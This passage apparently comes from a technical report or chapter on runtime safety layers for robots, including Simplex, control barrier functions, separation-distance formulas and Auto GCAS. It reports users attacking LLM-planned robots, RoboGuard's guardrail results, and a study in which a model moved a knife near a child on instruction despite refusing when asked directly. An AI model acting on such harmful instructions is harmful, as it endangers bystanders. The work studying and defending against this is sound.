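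A monitor that can do more than halt the program can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor able to insert and suppress actions can enforce every safety property and some rules that require good things to happen. A backup controller inserts actions in this sense. In the mathematical model, an inserted action always takes effect, but a robot sent to catch a falling person may arrive too late.

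Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot that tried to keep humans safe (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014, *Towards an ethical robot*). They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in teaching laboratories, and gave one of them a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicted in real time how each action the robot could take would affect itself and others. If a human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human.

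Another e-puck stood in for a human and drove towards a virtual hole in the floor that it couldn't sense. The first robot left its route, headed the other off, and then went on to its goal. It succeeded in every run. The team then added a second "human" heading for the hole, and deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that in 33 runs the robot saved one of the two 16 times and both 3 times. In the other 14 runs it saved neither, although it had time to save one. Videos showed it starting towards one, detecting the other, and changing course, which used up the time it needed.

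The engine kept switching actions because the best action for the moment kept changing. A layer with only one response can't have this problem, but one that chooses between several escape manoeuvres can, for instance by swerving left and then right around a person. It needs a rule that makes it finish a manoeuvre once started unless another is much better.

In an article on Robohub, Winfield describes a more modest use of the same simulator, which only blocks actions with unsafe predicted outcomes and leaves the ordinary controller to choose from the rest. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four experiments in which a humanoid robot ran an "Ethical Layer" of the more ambitious kind and a second humanoid stood in for the person. Both versions depend on accurate predictions, which are harder to make for people than for e-pucks.

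### Harm that depends on meaning

A laser scanner can't recognise the danger when a robot hands a knife to a child, or bleach to someone who is cleaning with ammonia. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, describes each hazard as an action and the properties of the objects involved that make it dangerous. A simple fail-safe layer measures few of those properties.

When a layer can't measure whether the robot is breaking a rule, it can enforce a stricter rule that it can measure. Schneider notes that a monitor that enforces a stronger rule also enforces the weaker one it implies, but forbids some harmless behavior as well. For example, a layer that never lets the robot bring any object within a metre of a person will stop it from handing a knife to a child, but also from handing anyone a cup of tea. That restriction is acceptable for a robot that tidies rooms, but it would make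 a robot that assists a person in bed useless.

Another answer is to remove the hazard. *HazardArena* (2026) tests whether learned robot programs avoid dangers of this kind. For its trials on a real arm, the researchers used a soft mannequin as the baby, left the cigarette unlit and unplugged the power strip. A supervisor watched every trial with an emergency stop within reach. In a home, the equivalent is to keep the knives in a drawer the robot can't open.

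If neither is possible, something has to interpret the scene, and in current research that is usually another AI model. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to translate hazards into regions of space. Given the scene and the task, the model selects from a fixed menu of safety functions and fills in the details. For example, it can mark the space above a laptop as somewhere the arm should not go. The arm's own controller has no information about hazards. This approach fits the hazard-to-rule procedure well because a simple monitor can check a marked region. But the model works from a single image taken before the arm moves, so the regions may be wrong if somebody then moves the laptop.

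*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the plans a large language model makes for a robot. The designer supplies general rules in plain English, such as not harming people. A second language model uses these rules and the robot's map of places and objects to derive specific rules for that building, such as not entering a particular area. This model isn't given the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use them to manipulate it. It writes the specific rules as formulas in temporal logic, and a conventional algorithm checks the proposed plan against them step by step. If the plan fails, the algorithm substitutes one that satisfies the formulas.

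The team tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled Jackal robot, with users trying to provoke dangerous behavior. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%, without making the robot worse at safe tasks. They also prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas. The proof doesn't cover whether the formulas are right, which depends on the map and on how the second model interprets the rules. If a person is missing from the map, the check can pass a plan that sends the robot into them.

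A plan check with a miss rate of 2.5% lets through one dangerous plan in 40. If a planner produced one dangerous plan every 1,000 hours, the check would miss one about every 40,000 hours, far more often than performance level e allows. So a plan check is worth having against harms that no simple sensor can detect, but it can't replace a scanner and a brake.

A check can help even when it uses the same model as the robot. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in control of a small arm and told it to move harmful objects, including a knife, to where they could hurt a child or a pet. The study ran each of three tasks five times. The model acted on dangerous instructions that it declined when it was first asked a separate question about safety. Asking that question before every task takes little extra work and is clearly worthwhile. The check still isn't independent,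 because a model that mistakes the knife for a spoon will probably make the same mistake during the check and during the task.

### Three ways to stop

For most hazards, the layer stops the robot. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to do this.

| Stop category | What happens | Bench arm | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Spring brakes clamp the joints | Collapses |
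| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a halt, then power goes off | Slows smoothly, then the brakes hold it | Can sit or kneel first |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a halt and stay powered | Motors hold the arm still | Stands and keeps balancing |

Category 0 relies on the fewest parts. It works without a working program or motor, and needs only a way to remove the motors' torque (a drive function called safe torque off) and a brake that closes by itself. A bolted-down arm has both and can't fall over. Category 1 is gentler on the gears and less likely to fling a part out of the gripper, but it depends on the drives to slow the arm properly. Designers can cover that weakness with a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has stopped. Category 2 lets work resume quickly, but the layer has to keep checking that the robot is standing still. The standard doesn't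 accept it as an emergency stop.

Even for the bench arm, stopping can be the wrong response. Masson cites a 2010 study by Malm and colleagues that found most accidents between people and robots involved crushing a person against an object. An arm that locks its brakes at that moment keeps the person pinned. The layer should stop the arm before it touches anyone, but the designer also has to plan for failures, for example with a hand-operated brake release that a co-worker can reach.

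### Robots that fall over

A walking robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting power, the most dependable way to stop a factory arm, therefore creates a new hazard by making the walking robot fall. If a 70-kilogram humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, more than 25 times the energy of the 10-kilogram arm moving at 2 metres per second.

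The alternatives keep the motors running. The robot can stand still, or it can sit down and then switch off. Both require a working balance program and the joint sensors, motors and battery it uses. These parts become part of the safety layer, so the designer has to show that they are reliable enough, which is much harder than showing that a spring will close a brake. If the balance program has failed, the robot will fall whatever the layer does, and the remaining protection is to keep people out of the area where it could land.

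Existing standards don't cover industrial mobile robots that balance actively well. According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. Factories are already using these robots, and a new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is meant to fill the gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which the text can still change a great deal.

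*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. A project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. The standard covers only industrial sites, so humanoids in homes will need a different one. It also excludes some of the jobs people might most want robots to do, such as work in nuclear plants or with molten metal.

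Until then, manufacturers and their customers have to make their own case that a robot is safe, and they usually do so by keeping people away from it. Agility Robotics, for example, has deployed its warehouse humanoid Digit in work areas that people stay out of while it is running. In 2025 the company announced a category 1 stop for Digit. This controlled stop reduces the number of falls, and keeping people out of the area means that a fall damages only the robot.

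### When the safe manoeuvre does the harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but couldn't avoid hitting her. It stopped, then drove off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

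The second movement was a safety function. Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe state, and had not detected the pedestrian beneath it. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was supposed to pull over. The engineering consultancy Exponent did the technical part of an investigation commissioned by Cruise's board. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car had incorrectly determined where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position. Without those errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

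Pulling over is often the right thing to do, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it. This car treated its failure to detect a person as evidence that nobody was there. In SMOF, engineers give each intervention a *precondition*, a statement of when the layer may use it. The arm lock, for example, works only if the arm is still folded. "Pull over" needs the precondition that the space under and around the car is clear, and the layer needs a sensor that can confirm it.

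If the layer can't confirm the precondition, it should fall back on a response that needs less information. After a collision, that means staying still until a person has checked. Koopman notes that Cruise's remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. If the car had waited for one of them to approve the pull-over, the likely downside would have been a blocked lane.

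## When the layer should take over

A safety layer has to act before the robot reaches a limit, because the robot and anyone walking towards it keep moving while the scanner finishes its sweep, the layer's computer processes the data, and the brakes slow the arm.

Designers look for the latest moment at which the backup still works, because a layer that acted very early would often stop the robot for no reason. If an arm's only backup is to brake, one formula gives that moment. Robots with more complicated backups need a prediction at every step.

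### The separation distance

The formula for an arm near people comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016. It gives the smallest distance between person and robot at which the robot must begin to stop. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes it as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0. The layer takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 seconds.

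| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel until the arm stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | The arm's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The arm's travel while braking, at half its speed on average | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C, Z_d, Z_r | Reach into the zone before detection, and errors in the measured positions of person and arm | Assumed | 0.20 m |
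| S_p | Separation distance | | 1.09 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the separation distance because they keep walking while the arm brakes. Reaction time also adds to the distance, since the person and arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second until the brakes engage. Doubling the reaction time to 0.2 seconds raises the separation distance from 1.09 metres to 1.35. Halving the arm's speed instead, with the same brakes, lowers it to 0.69 metres.

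In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions of the main robot standard and found that the new one, ISO 10218-2:2025, had moved the separation formulas into its Annex L, which is binding. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers only industrial workplaces where the people nearby are working adults, and excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. Designers of household robots can use the same formulas but have to justify the numbers they put into them.

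The assumed walking speed matters most. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, sets the approach speed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. A person running at 3 metres per second would need 1.65 metres in the example above, so a layer set to 1.09 metres would not stop the arm in time. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace was small, which gave a separation distance of 0.35 metres instead of the 0.53 that the standard walking speed would have given. A lower speed may be reasonable for someone seated at a bench, but the designer needs a reason why nobody can walk up to the arm.

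The reaction and braking times must be worst-case values, because a person may step in when the computer is busiest and the arm is carrying its heaviest load. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the functional-safety standards require designers to include the longest execution times and the effects of hardware faults. The paper's framework leaves out the stopping distance S_s because it is designed to slow the robot so that it never has to stop. A fail-safe layer must include S_s, because it has to work when the slowing has failed.

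The term C is needed because a sensor may not register a hand until part of it is already inside the detection zone, as DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes in its guidance on three-dimensional sensors. For a light curtain, a row of parallel beams, the humanoid study gives C as 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres therefore needs an extra 128 millimetres.

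The calculation is harder for walking robots. A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance program and on where it is in its stride, so the same study could only use the longest stopping time measured. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, which adds its speed to the person's. The study limited that effect by restricting where and how fast the robot could walk.

### From stopping to slowing

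A designer can also turn the formula around and ask how fast the arm may move at a given distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the result:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a the arm's braking rate, T the reaction time, d the current distance, and C all the allowances together. With their settings of v_h = 1.6 metres per second, a = 2.5 metres per second squared, T = 0.15 seconds and C = 0.25 metres, the arm may move at about 1.0 metre per second when the person is 1.5 metres away, and at 0.56 metres per second when the person is 1 metre away. It must be stationary when the person is 0.49 metres away.

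Many work cells use a simpler version with two zones. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) considers, a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm moves at full speed until someone enters the warning field, slows linearly as they come closer, and stops when they reach the protective field. This linear rule is safe if the speeds at both boundaries satisfy the formula, because the permitted speed rises steeply with distance at first and then levels off, so a straight line between two points on its curve stays below the curve.

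### Simplex

The separation formula works because braking is simple. An aircraft that has to roll and climb, or a delivery robot that has to steer back onto a path, needs a more general rule. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture provides one by switching to the backup controller at the edge of the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues set the rule out as a short algorithm, which the layer repeats many times a second:

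1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the robot's condition one step later if it follows that command.
3. If the predicted condition is still inside the recoverable set, the command goes to the motors.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over.

The rule keeps a robot that starts inside the recoverable set from leaving it, because the layer passes a command only if it leads to another recoverable condition. By definition, the backup controller can keep the robot safe when it starts from any such condition.

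For example, a cart might be driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the backup controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so the cart needs v²/2a, or 1 metre, to stop.

| Distance to wall | Proposed command at 2 m/s | Predicted distance and speed after 0.1 s | Distance then needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 m | Hold speed | 1.10 m at 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | Command passes |
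| 1.30 m | Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 1.095 m at 2.1 m/s | 1.103 m | Backup brakes |
| 1.10 m | Hold speed | 0.90 m at 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | Backup brakes |

In the last row, the backup takes over while the cart can still stop, and the cart comes to rest 10 centimetres from the wall. If the monitor had checked only the current condition, it would have let the cart continue, because 1.10 metres is enough room to stop. By the next check, the cart would have had only 0.90 metres left and would have hit the wall at about 0.6 metres per second, even under full braking.

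The designer also has to decide when the monitor should return control to the main program. If it does so as soon as the next command looks recoverable, the brakes can come on and off repeatedly. For example, when the braking cart has slowed to 1 metre per second with 0.35 metres left, it can hold that speed for one more step and still stop in time, so the monitor would release the brakes and apply them again a tenth of a second later. Engineers call this *chatter*. It wears out machinery and gives passengers an uncomfortable ride.

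The usual fix is to latch the intervention, which means keeping the backup in charge until the robot meets a separate release condition. The cart might have to stop completely, or a person might have to reset it. The robot loses some working time, but people get a clear sign that something went wrong, so latching is a sensible default for any robot that can safely stand still.

### Finding the recoverable set

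The cart's recoverable set can be written in one line of algebra, but most robots have no such formula. Engineers can calculate the set in advance, but for a robot with many joints this may require simplifications that exclude some conditions from which the robot could recover, so the layer intervenes earlier than necessary.

Designers can also let the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. The simulated manoeuvre has to stay within the safety limits and end in a small set of conditions that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still or circling at a safe height. This approach works better in changing surroundings, because the monitor needs only new inputs, not a new set of safe conditions. But small prediction errors grow, so Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions are less accurate for longer manoeuvres. Designers can shorten the simulation by finding a larger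 set of safe end conditions in advance.

### Checking the backup plan at run time

Ordinary Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have verified. Verifying it is easy when the backup is a brake but hard when it has to coordinate several aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues removed this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) by checking each backup plan just before the robot might need it.

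The backup controller takes the main controller's proposed command and adds further commands that should bring the robot to safety. The monitor simulates this whole plan. If the robot stays safe throughout the simulation and ends in a state it can hold indefinitely, the monitor stores the plan and the robot carries out the first command. Otherwise, the robot continues with the plan stored earlier.

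At 1.30 metres from the wall, the cart's plan might be "hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake until stopped". The monitor predicts a stop 10 centimetres short of the wall, so it accepts and stores the plan, and the cart holds its speed. At 1.10 metres, the backup controller proposes the same plan. This time the cart would hit the wall, so the monitor rejects the new plan and the cart carries out the rest of the stored one by braking immediately.

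The backup controller can therefore be a neural network, or even a program with known bugs, because a bad plan never replaces a good one. Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 F-16s flying across a circle towards one another. Two aircraft collided when neural networks controlled them without the checks. With the checks, all 15 crossed at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern resembling a roundabout.

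The system also stays safe when the computer is slow. If a simulation takes too long, the monitor abandons it and uses the stored plan. The robot may then stop more often than necessary, which reduces productivity.

The monitor still has to be correct, and it now does more work than in ordinary Simplex. It also has to start with a safe plan already stored. Above all, it depends on an accurate model of the robot. If a wet floor reduces the cart's braking from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the cart needs 1.33 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.8 metres per second, even though its plan passed the check. Designers can guard against this by assuming the weakest braking they expect when checking every plan, although the cart will then stop earlier on a dry floor.

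### Control barrier functions

Simplex either passes a command or replaces it. A *control barrier function* instead lets the layer adjust the command gradually as the robot approaches the edge of the recoverable set. Engineers define a safety measure h that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The layer then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. With α = 2 per second, h may shrink by up to 1 metre per second when it is 0.5 metres, but only by 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres. It therefore never becomes negative, provided that the motors can always satisfy the condition.

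For the cart, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − v²/2a. If u is the cart's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

At 2 metres per second with α = 2, when h is 1 metre, the cart may hold its speed but not accelerate. When h is 0.5 metres, it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder, and when h reaches zero, it must brake fully, at 2 metres per second squared. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so the layer always has a permitted command as long as the brakes perform as expected.

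The gentler response begins earlier. A cart travelling at 2 metres per second has to stop accelerating 2 metres from the wall, whereas Simplex would let it hold its speed until it was about 1.1 metres away. A larger α delays the intervention but makes it more abrupt. With α = 10, the cart can hold its speed until h is 0.2 metres, which is 1.2 metres from the wall.

A robot arm has many joints and many points that could hit someone, so the layer has to satisfy several such conditions at once. At each step, an optimisation program searches for the command that meets all of them and is closest to the one the main controller issued. Hobbs and colleagues describe the result as smoother than switching.

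Parma and colleagues built a barrier function from the separation rule and tested it on a Universal Robots UR10e arm, first in simulation and then in the laboratory. They measured safety as the smallest predicted distance between person and arm during an emergency stop, minus a fixed margin. In a simulated run of just over four hours, an arm with a conventional speed limit completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. The same arm with a basic barrier filter completed 994, but it strayed far from its path to avoid the person. A swerving arm could hit a fixture or confuse the person beside it, so the team built a version that slows along the path and limits how far the arm can leave it. This version cut the average path error by 63%.

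The large gain in laps comes partly from the barrier filter's use of the person's measured speed and acceleration, whereas the conventional limit assumed that the person kept approaching at a constant speed. Relying on these measurements makes the arm more productive but leaves less protection against sudden movements. When moving at 1 metre per second, the arm needs 0.55 seconds to react and stop. A person who lunges from a standstill at 3 metres per second squared covers about 0.45 metres in that time, which is more than the margin of 0.25 metres. If the arm was already at the edge of its permitted range, the person could reach it before it stopped.

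Sometimes the optimisation program finds no command that satisfies every condition, for example because a sensor reading arrived late. Parma and colleagues then make the arm brake as hard as it can. Braking is the right fallback for a bolted-down arm, but a designer whose robot can't safely stop needs to show that the program will always find a command.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Simplex | Black-Box Simplex | Control barrier function |
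|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Abrupt, and can chatter unless latched | Abrupt when the stored plan takes over | Usually gradual |
| Computing load | Low if engineers calculate the recoverable set in advance | High, because the monitor simulates a whole plan at each step | Moderate for many robots, but high when the optimisation is complicated |
| What engineers must know | A verified backup controller and its recoverable set | An accurate model and a condition the robot can hold indefinitely | An accurate model and a measure h whose condition the motors can always meet |

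Researchers disagree about whether switching or barrier functions give smoother commands. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and recommend barrier functions to prevent it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say instead that barrier filters chatter near the edge of the safe set because small fluctuations turn the constraints on and off. Both can be right, because the barrier condition gives smooth commands when the measurements are smooth, but a noisy distance reading makes h jump, and the permitted command jumps with it. A larger α makes the jumps in the command worse.

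For an arm that can safely stand still, the best arrangement is often a barrier filter that slows the arm in everyday use, with a much simpler monitor behind it that brakes at the separation distance. The filter lets work continue, and the monitor keeps people's safety from depending on an optimisation program. In the UR10e tests, the controllers ran under Ubuntu, a general-purpose operating system, and a camera tracked the person's joints, but a scanner wired to the brakes needs neither Ubuntu nor joint tracking. Simplex is the better choice when the backup does more than brake but engineers can still verify it. Black-Box Simplex is worth its computing load when nobody can verify the backup in advance.

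### Missed breaches and false trips

All of these methods depend on measurements, which are sometimes wrong. The more evidence the layer requires before it acts, the less often it will stop the robot unnecessarily, but the more real breaches it will miss.

Without the allowances, the arm from the separation example needs 0.89 metres of real distance to stop in time. Suppose the scanner's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and a worker normally stands 1.20 metres away.

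| Layer acts below a measured distance of | Chance per reading of missing a person at 0.89 m | Chance per reading of a false trip with the worker at 1.20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 m | 1 in 44 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1.09 m | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 72 |

With a false-trip rate of 1 in 72 and 30 independent readings a second, the arm would stop unnecessarily about every two and a half seconds. Requiring two low readings in a row would reduce this to about once every three minutes, but the person and the arm would come another 9 centimetres closer in the thirtieth of a second that the extra reading takes.

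A better sensor makes both errors less likely. If the standard deviation were 2.5 centimetres, a threshold of 1.04 metres would bring the chance of each below one in a billion per reading. Real sensors rarely do this well, because dust, reflections and faults cause large measurement errors more often than a bell curve predicts. Even so, the designer should improve the sensor before arguing about the threshold.

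Moving the worker's station can help just as much. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* uses a camera to map where people spend their time. A program then calculates the permitted speed and safety distance for that layout and suggests new zones. Engineers can compare these with the old ones for cost, cycle time and use of space. If the worker in the example stood 1.5 metres away, the layer could keep the safer threshold and almost never stop the arm by mistake.

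The right balance between missed dangers and false alarms depends on how much harm each can do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with fighter aircraft. Lift doors should almost never miss a person in the way, and a false alarm does little harm because people can take the stairs. In a fighter, an unnecessary manoeuvre can ruin the mission or endanger the pilot, so the designers of its safety layer had to keep false alarms extremely rare.

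### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS is the layer that pulled an unconscious student pilot's F-16 out of a dive in 2016. It is a form of Simplex in which the backup controller has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. The computer starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path touches the buffer.

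To find out how late an automatic recovery should begin, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. For each start, they measured the *time available*, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. The designers concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in that time. The system therefore has to act in the short interval after an alert pilot would have pulled up and before the ground becomes unavoidable.

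The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to getting the system accepted. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, likewise states that the system should activate only when it has to. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller buffers for low-level flying, which gives less protection.

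Auto GCAS also stays inactive when a subsystem it depends on fails, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An F-16 can't stop in midair, but its pilot can usually fly it safely without Auto GCAS. A bench arm can stop, so its layer should stop it when a scanner fails rather than stay inactive. Robot designers should copy this feature of Auto GCAS only if an unnecessary intervention is more dangerous than having no layer.

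The automatic ground collision avoidance system has a good record. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

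A 2% miss rate would be far too high for a layer that had to step in every day to stop a factory arm from hitting someone. It is acceptable in an aircraft because the pilot avoids the ground on almost every flight, so the layer rarely has to act. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes in order to keep false trips rare. Otherwise, it might have saved far fewer people.

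### More than one way to recover

A layer with several backup manoeuvres can wait longer before it acts. Suppose the cart can also swerve around an obstacle, and needs 0.7 metres to do so at 2 metres per second. If the space beside the obstacle is clear, the cart is recoverable until it is 0.7 metres away; otherwise the limit is still 1 metre. The recoverable set now contains every condition from which at least one manoeuvre works.

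Some aircraft already have safety systems that take over to avoid a crash. The F-16's ground-avoidance system needs only one escape manoeuvre, but experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft choose from three or more, and a companion system that prevents mid-air collisions considers nine. A common rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre is still available and then use it. This keeps false trips low but leaves no alternative if that manoeuvre fails, so on a robot working near people, the layer should take over while two are still available.

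Jäger and colleagues applied the idea to wheeled robots that follow a path outdoors, as a delivery robot might. Before the robot runs, their method calculates a recoverable set for each backup controller under many conditions. While the robot runs, the monitor combines the sets that fit the current situation. A single set for every situation would have to be small enough for the worst one, so the layer would take over too early in the others. The monitor can also switch from one backup controller to another during a recovery.

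The team tested the method in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and when the main controller was a program trained to imitate examples of driving. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to reach a decision but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, so a designer who allowed only for the average would have left far too little time. Even the worst case took less than a tenth of the time between control steps.

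Two backup controllers that each keep a robot stable on their own can make it unstable if the monitor switches between them too quickly. Control engineers therefore often require a minimum *dwell time*, the time one controller must run before the next switch. Jäger and colleagues calculate timing limits in advance along with the recoverable sets, and their monitor can choose among the backup controllers to shorten the recovery.

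Recovery time matters most when people are nearby. If a robot takes 2 seconds to reach a safe state, a walking person can come 3.2 metres closer before it does. The designer can limit this by setting a deadline and counting a condition as recoverable only if the backup can reach a safe state in time. If the cart must stop within 0.8 seconds of its brakes engaging, its recoverable set excludes any speed above 1.6 metres per second, however far away the wall is.

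## Keeping the layer out of the main program's reach

Even a monitor with perfect timing can't protect anyone if the main program can send commands that bypass it, overwrite its limits or crash its computer. Computer security engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Users could write their own programs, so a hostile user could try to take control of the operating system, which was supposed to keep secret files from people without clearance.

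Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every attempt, without exception.
- The programs it checks can't alter it.
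- It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

A robot's main program is rarely hostile, but the worst-command test already treats it as if it were.

### The three requirements in a robot

Every electric motor needs current to turn, so the best place to check all movements is at the drives that supply it. If the layer only filters messages from the planning program, it misses commands from a handheld control panel, a diagnostic laptop or a second program added later. A layer that can shut off the drives can stop the motors regardless of where the command came from. It also has to cover parts that don't use those drives, such as a gripper that runs on compressed air.

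Anderson describes a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system was working on the program's behalf. Any code that runs unchecked becomes part of the security mechanism, so it has to be as hard to alter and as thoroughly tested as the rest of that mechanism. This operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and test teams had broken into it several times.

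A robot has the same gap if its service mode turns the safety layer off so that a technician can move the arm with the gate open. According to *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), European machinery law instead allows the machine to move in that mode only while someone holds down a control, and only under safer conditions, such as a low speed limit. The layer therefore switches to a different rule and keeps checking. Selecting the mode is also a safety function, because a fault in the switch could apply the wrong rule.

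To prevent alteration, designers must ensure that the main program can't write to the layer's memory, change its limits or replace its software. The study's second volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), also requires protection against manual alteration. That is harder in a factory, where people with tools sometimes bypass a layer on purpose.

The size requirement exists because a small mechanism allows a stronger test than trying to break in. Anderson notes that if a team of expert attackers finds no way in, the security of the system is still unknown. If a monitor compares one of 1,000 possible distances with one of 1,000 possible speeds, engineers can try all million combinations in under 17 minutes at 1,000 a second. A monitor that takes a small black-and-white camera image as its input has more possible inputs than anyone could ever test, a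 number with over 700,000 digits.

Anderson doubted that anyone could make an existing computer secure by adding protection afterwards. Adding protection to an existing robot is easier, because a factory can often fit a scanner to an old arm and connect it to the motors' power supply. But Anderson's principles also assume that the hardware works and that nobody can physically get at it. Designers of a robot's safety layer can't assume that the hardware works, because cables break and chips fail, so they usually duplicate the important parts.

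### Following one stop signal

Suppose the bench arm must stay below 250 millimetres per second while a worker is near, and a bug in the main program commands a higher speed. Werner and colleagues describe a typical design in which the stop signal travels to the motor through two separate channels.

Two sensors called encoders measure how fast the motor turns. Each sends its reading to a different processor, which compares the speed with the limit. If either processor detects that the arm is moving too fast, it can stop the motor by itself.

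The processors also compare their results. If one calculates a speed of 100 millimetres per second and the other 200, at least one is wrong, even though both speeds are allowed. Neither processor can determine which, so the arm stops. Because two sensors never agree exactly, designers allow a small difference for a short time.

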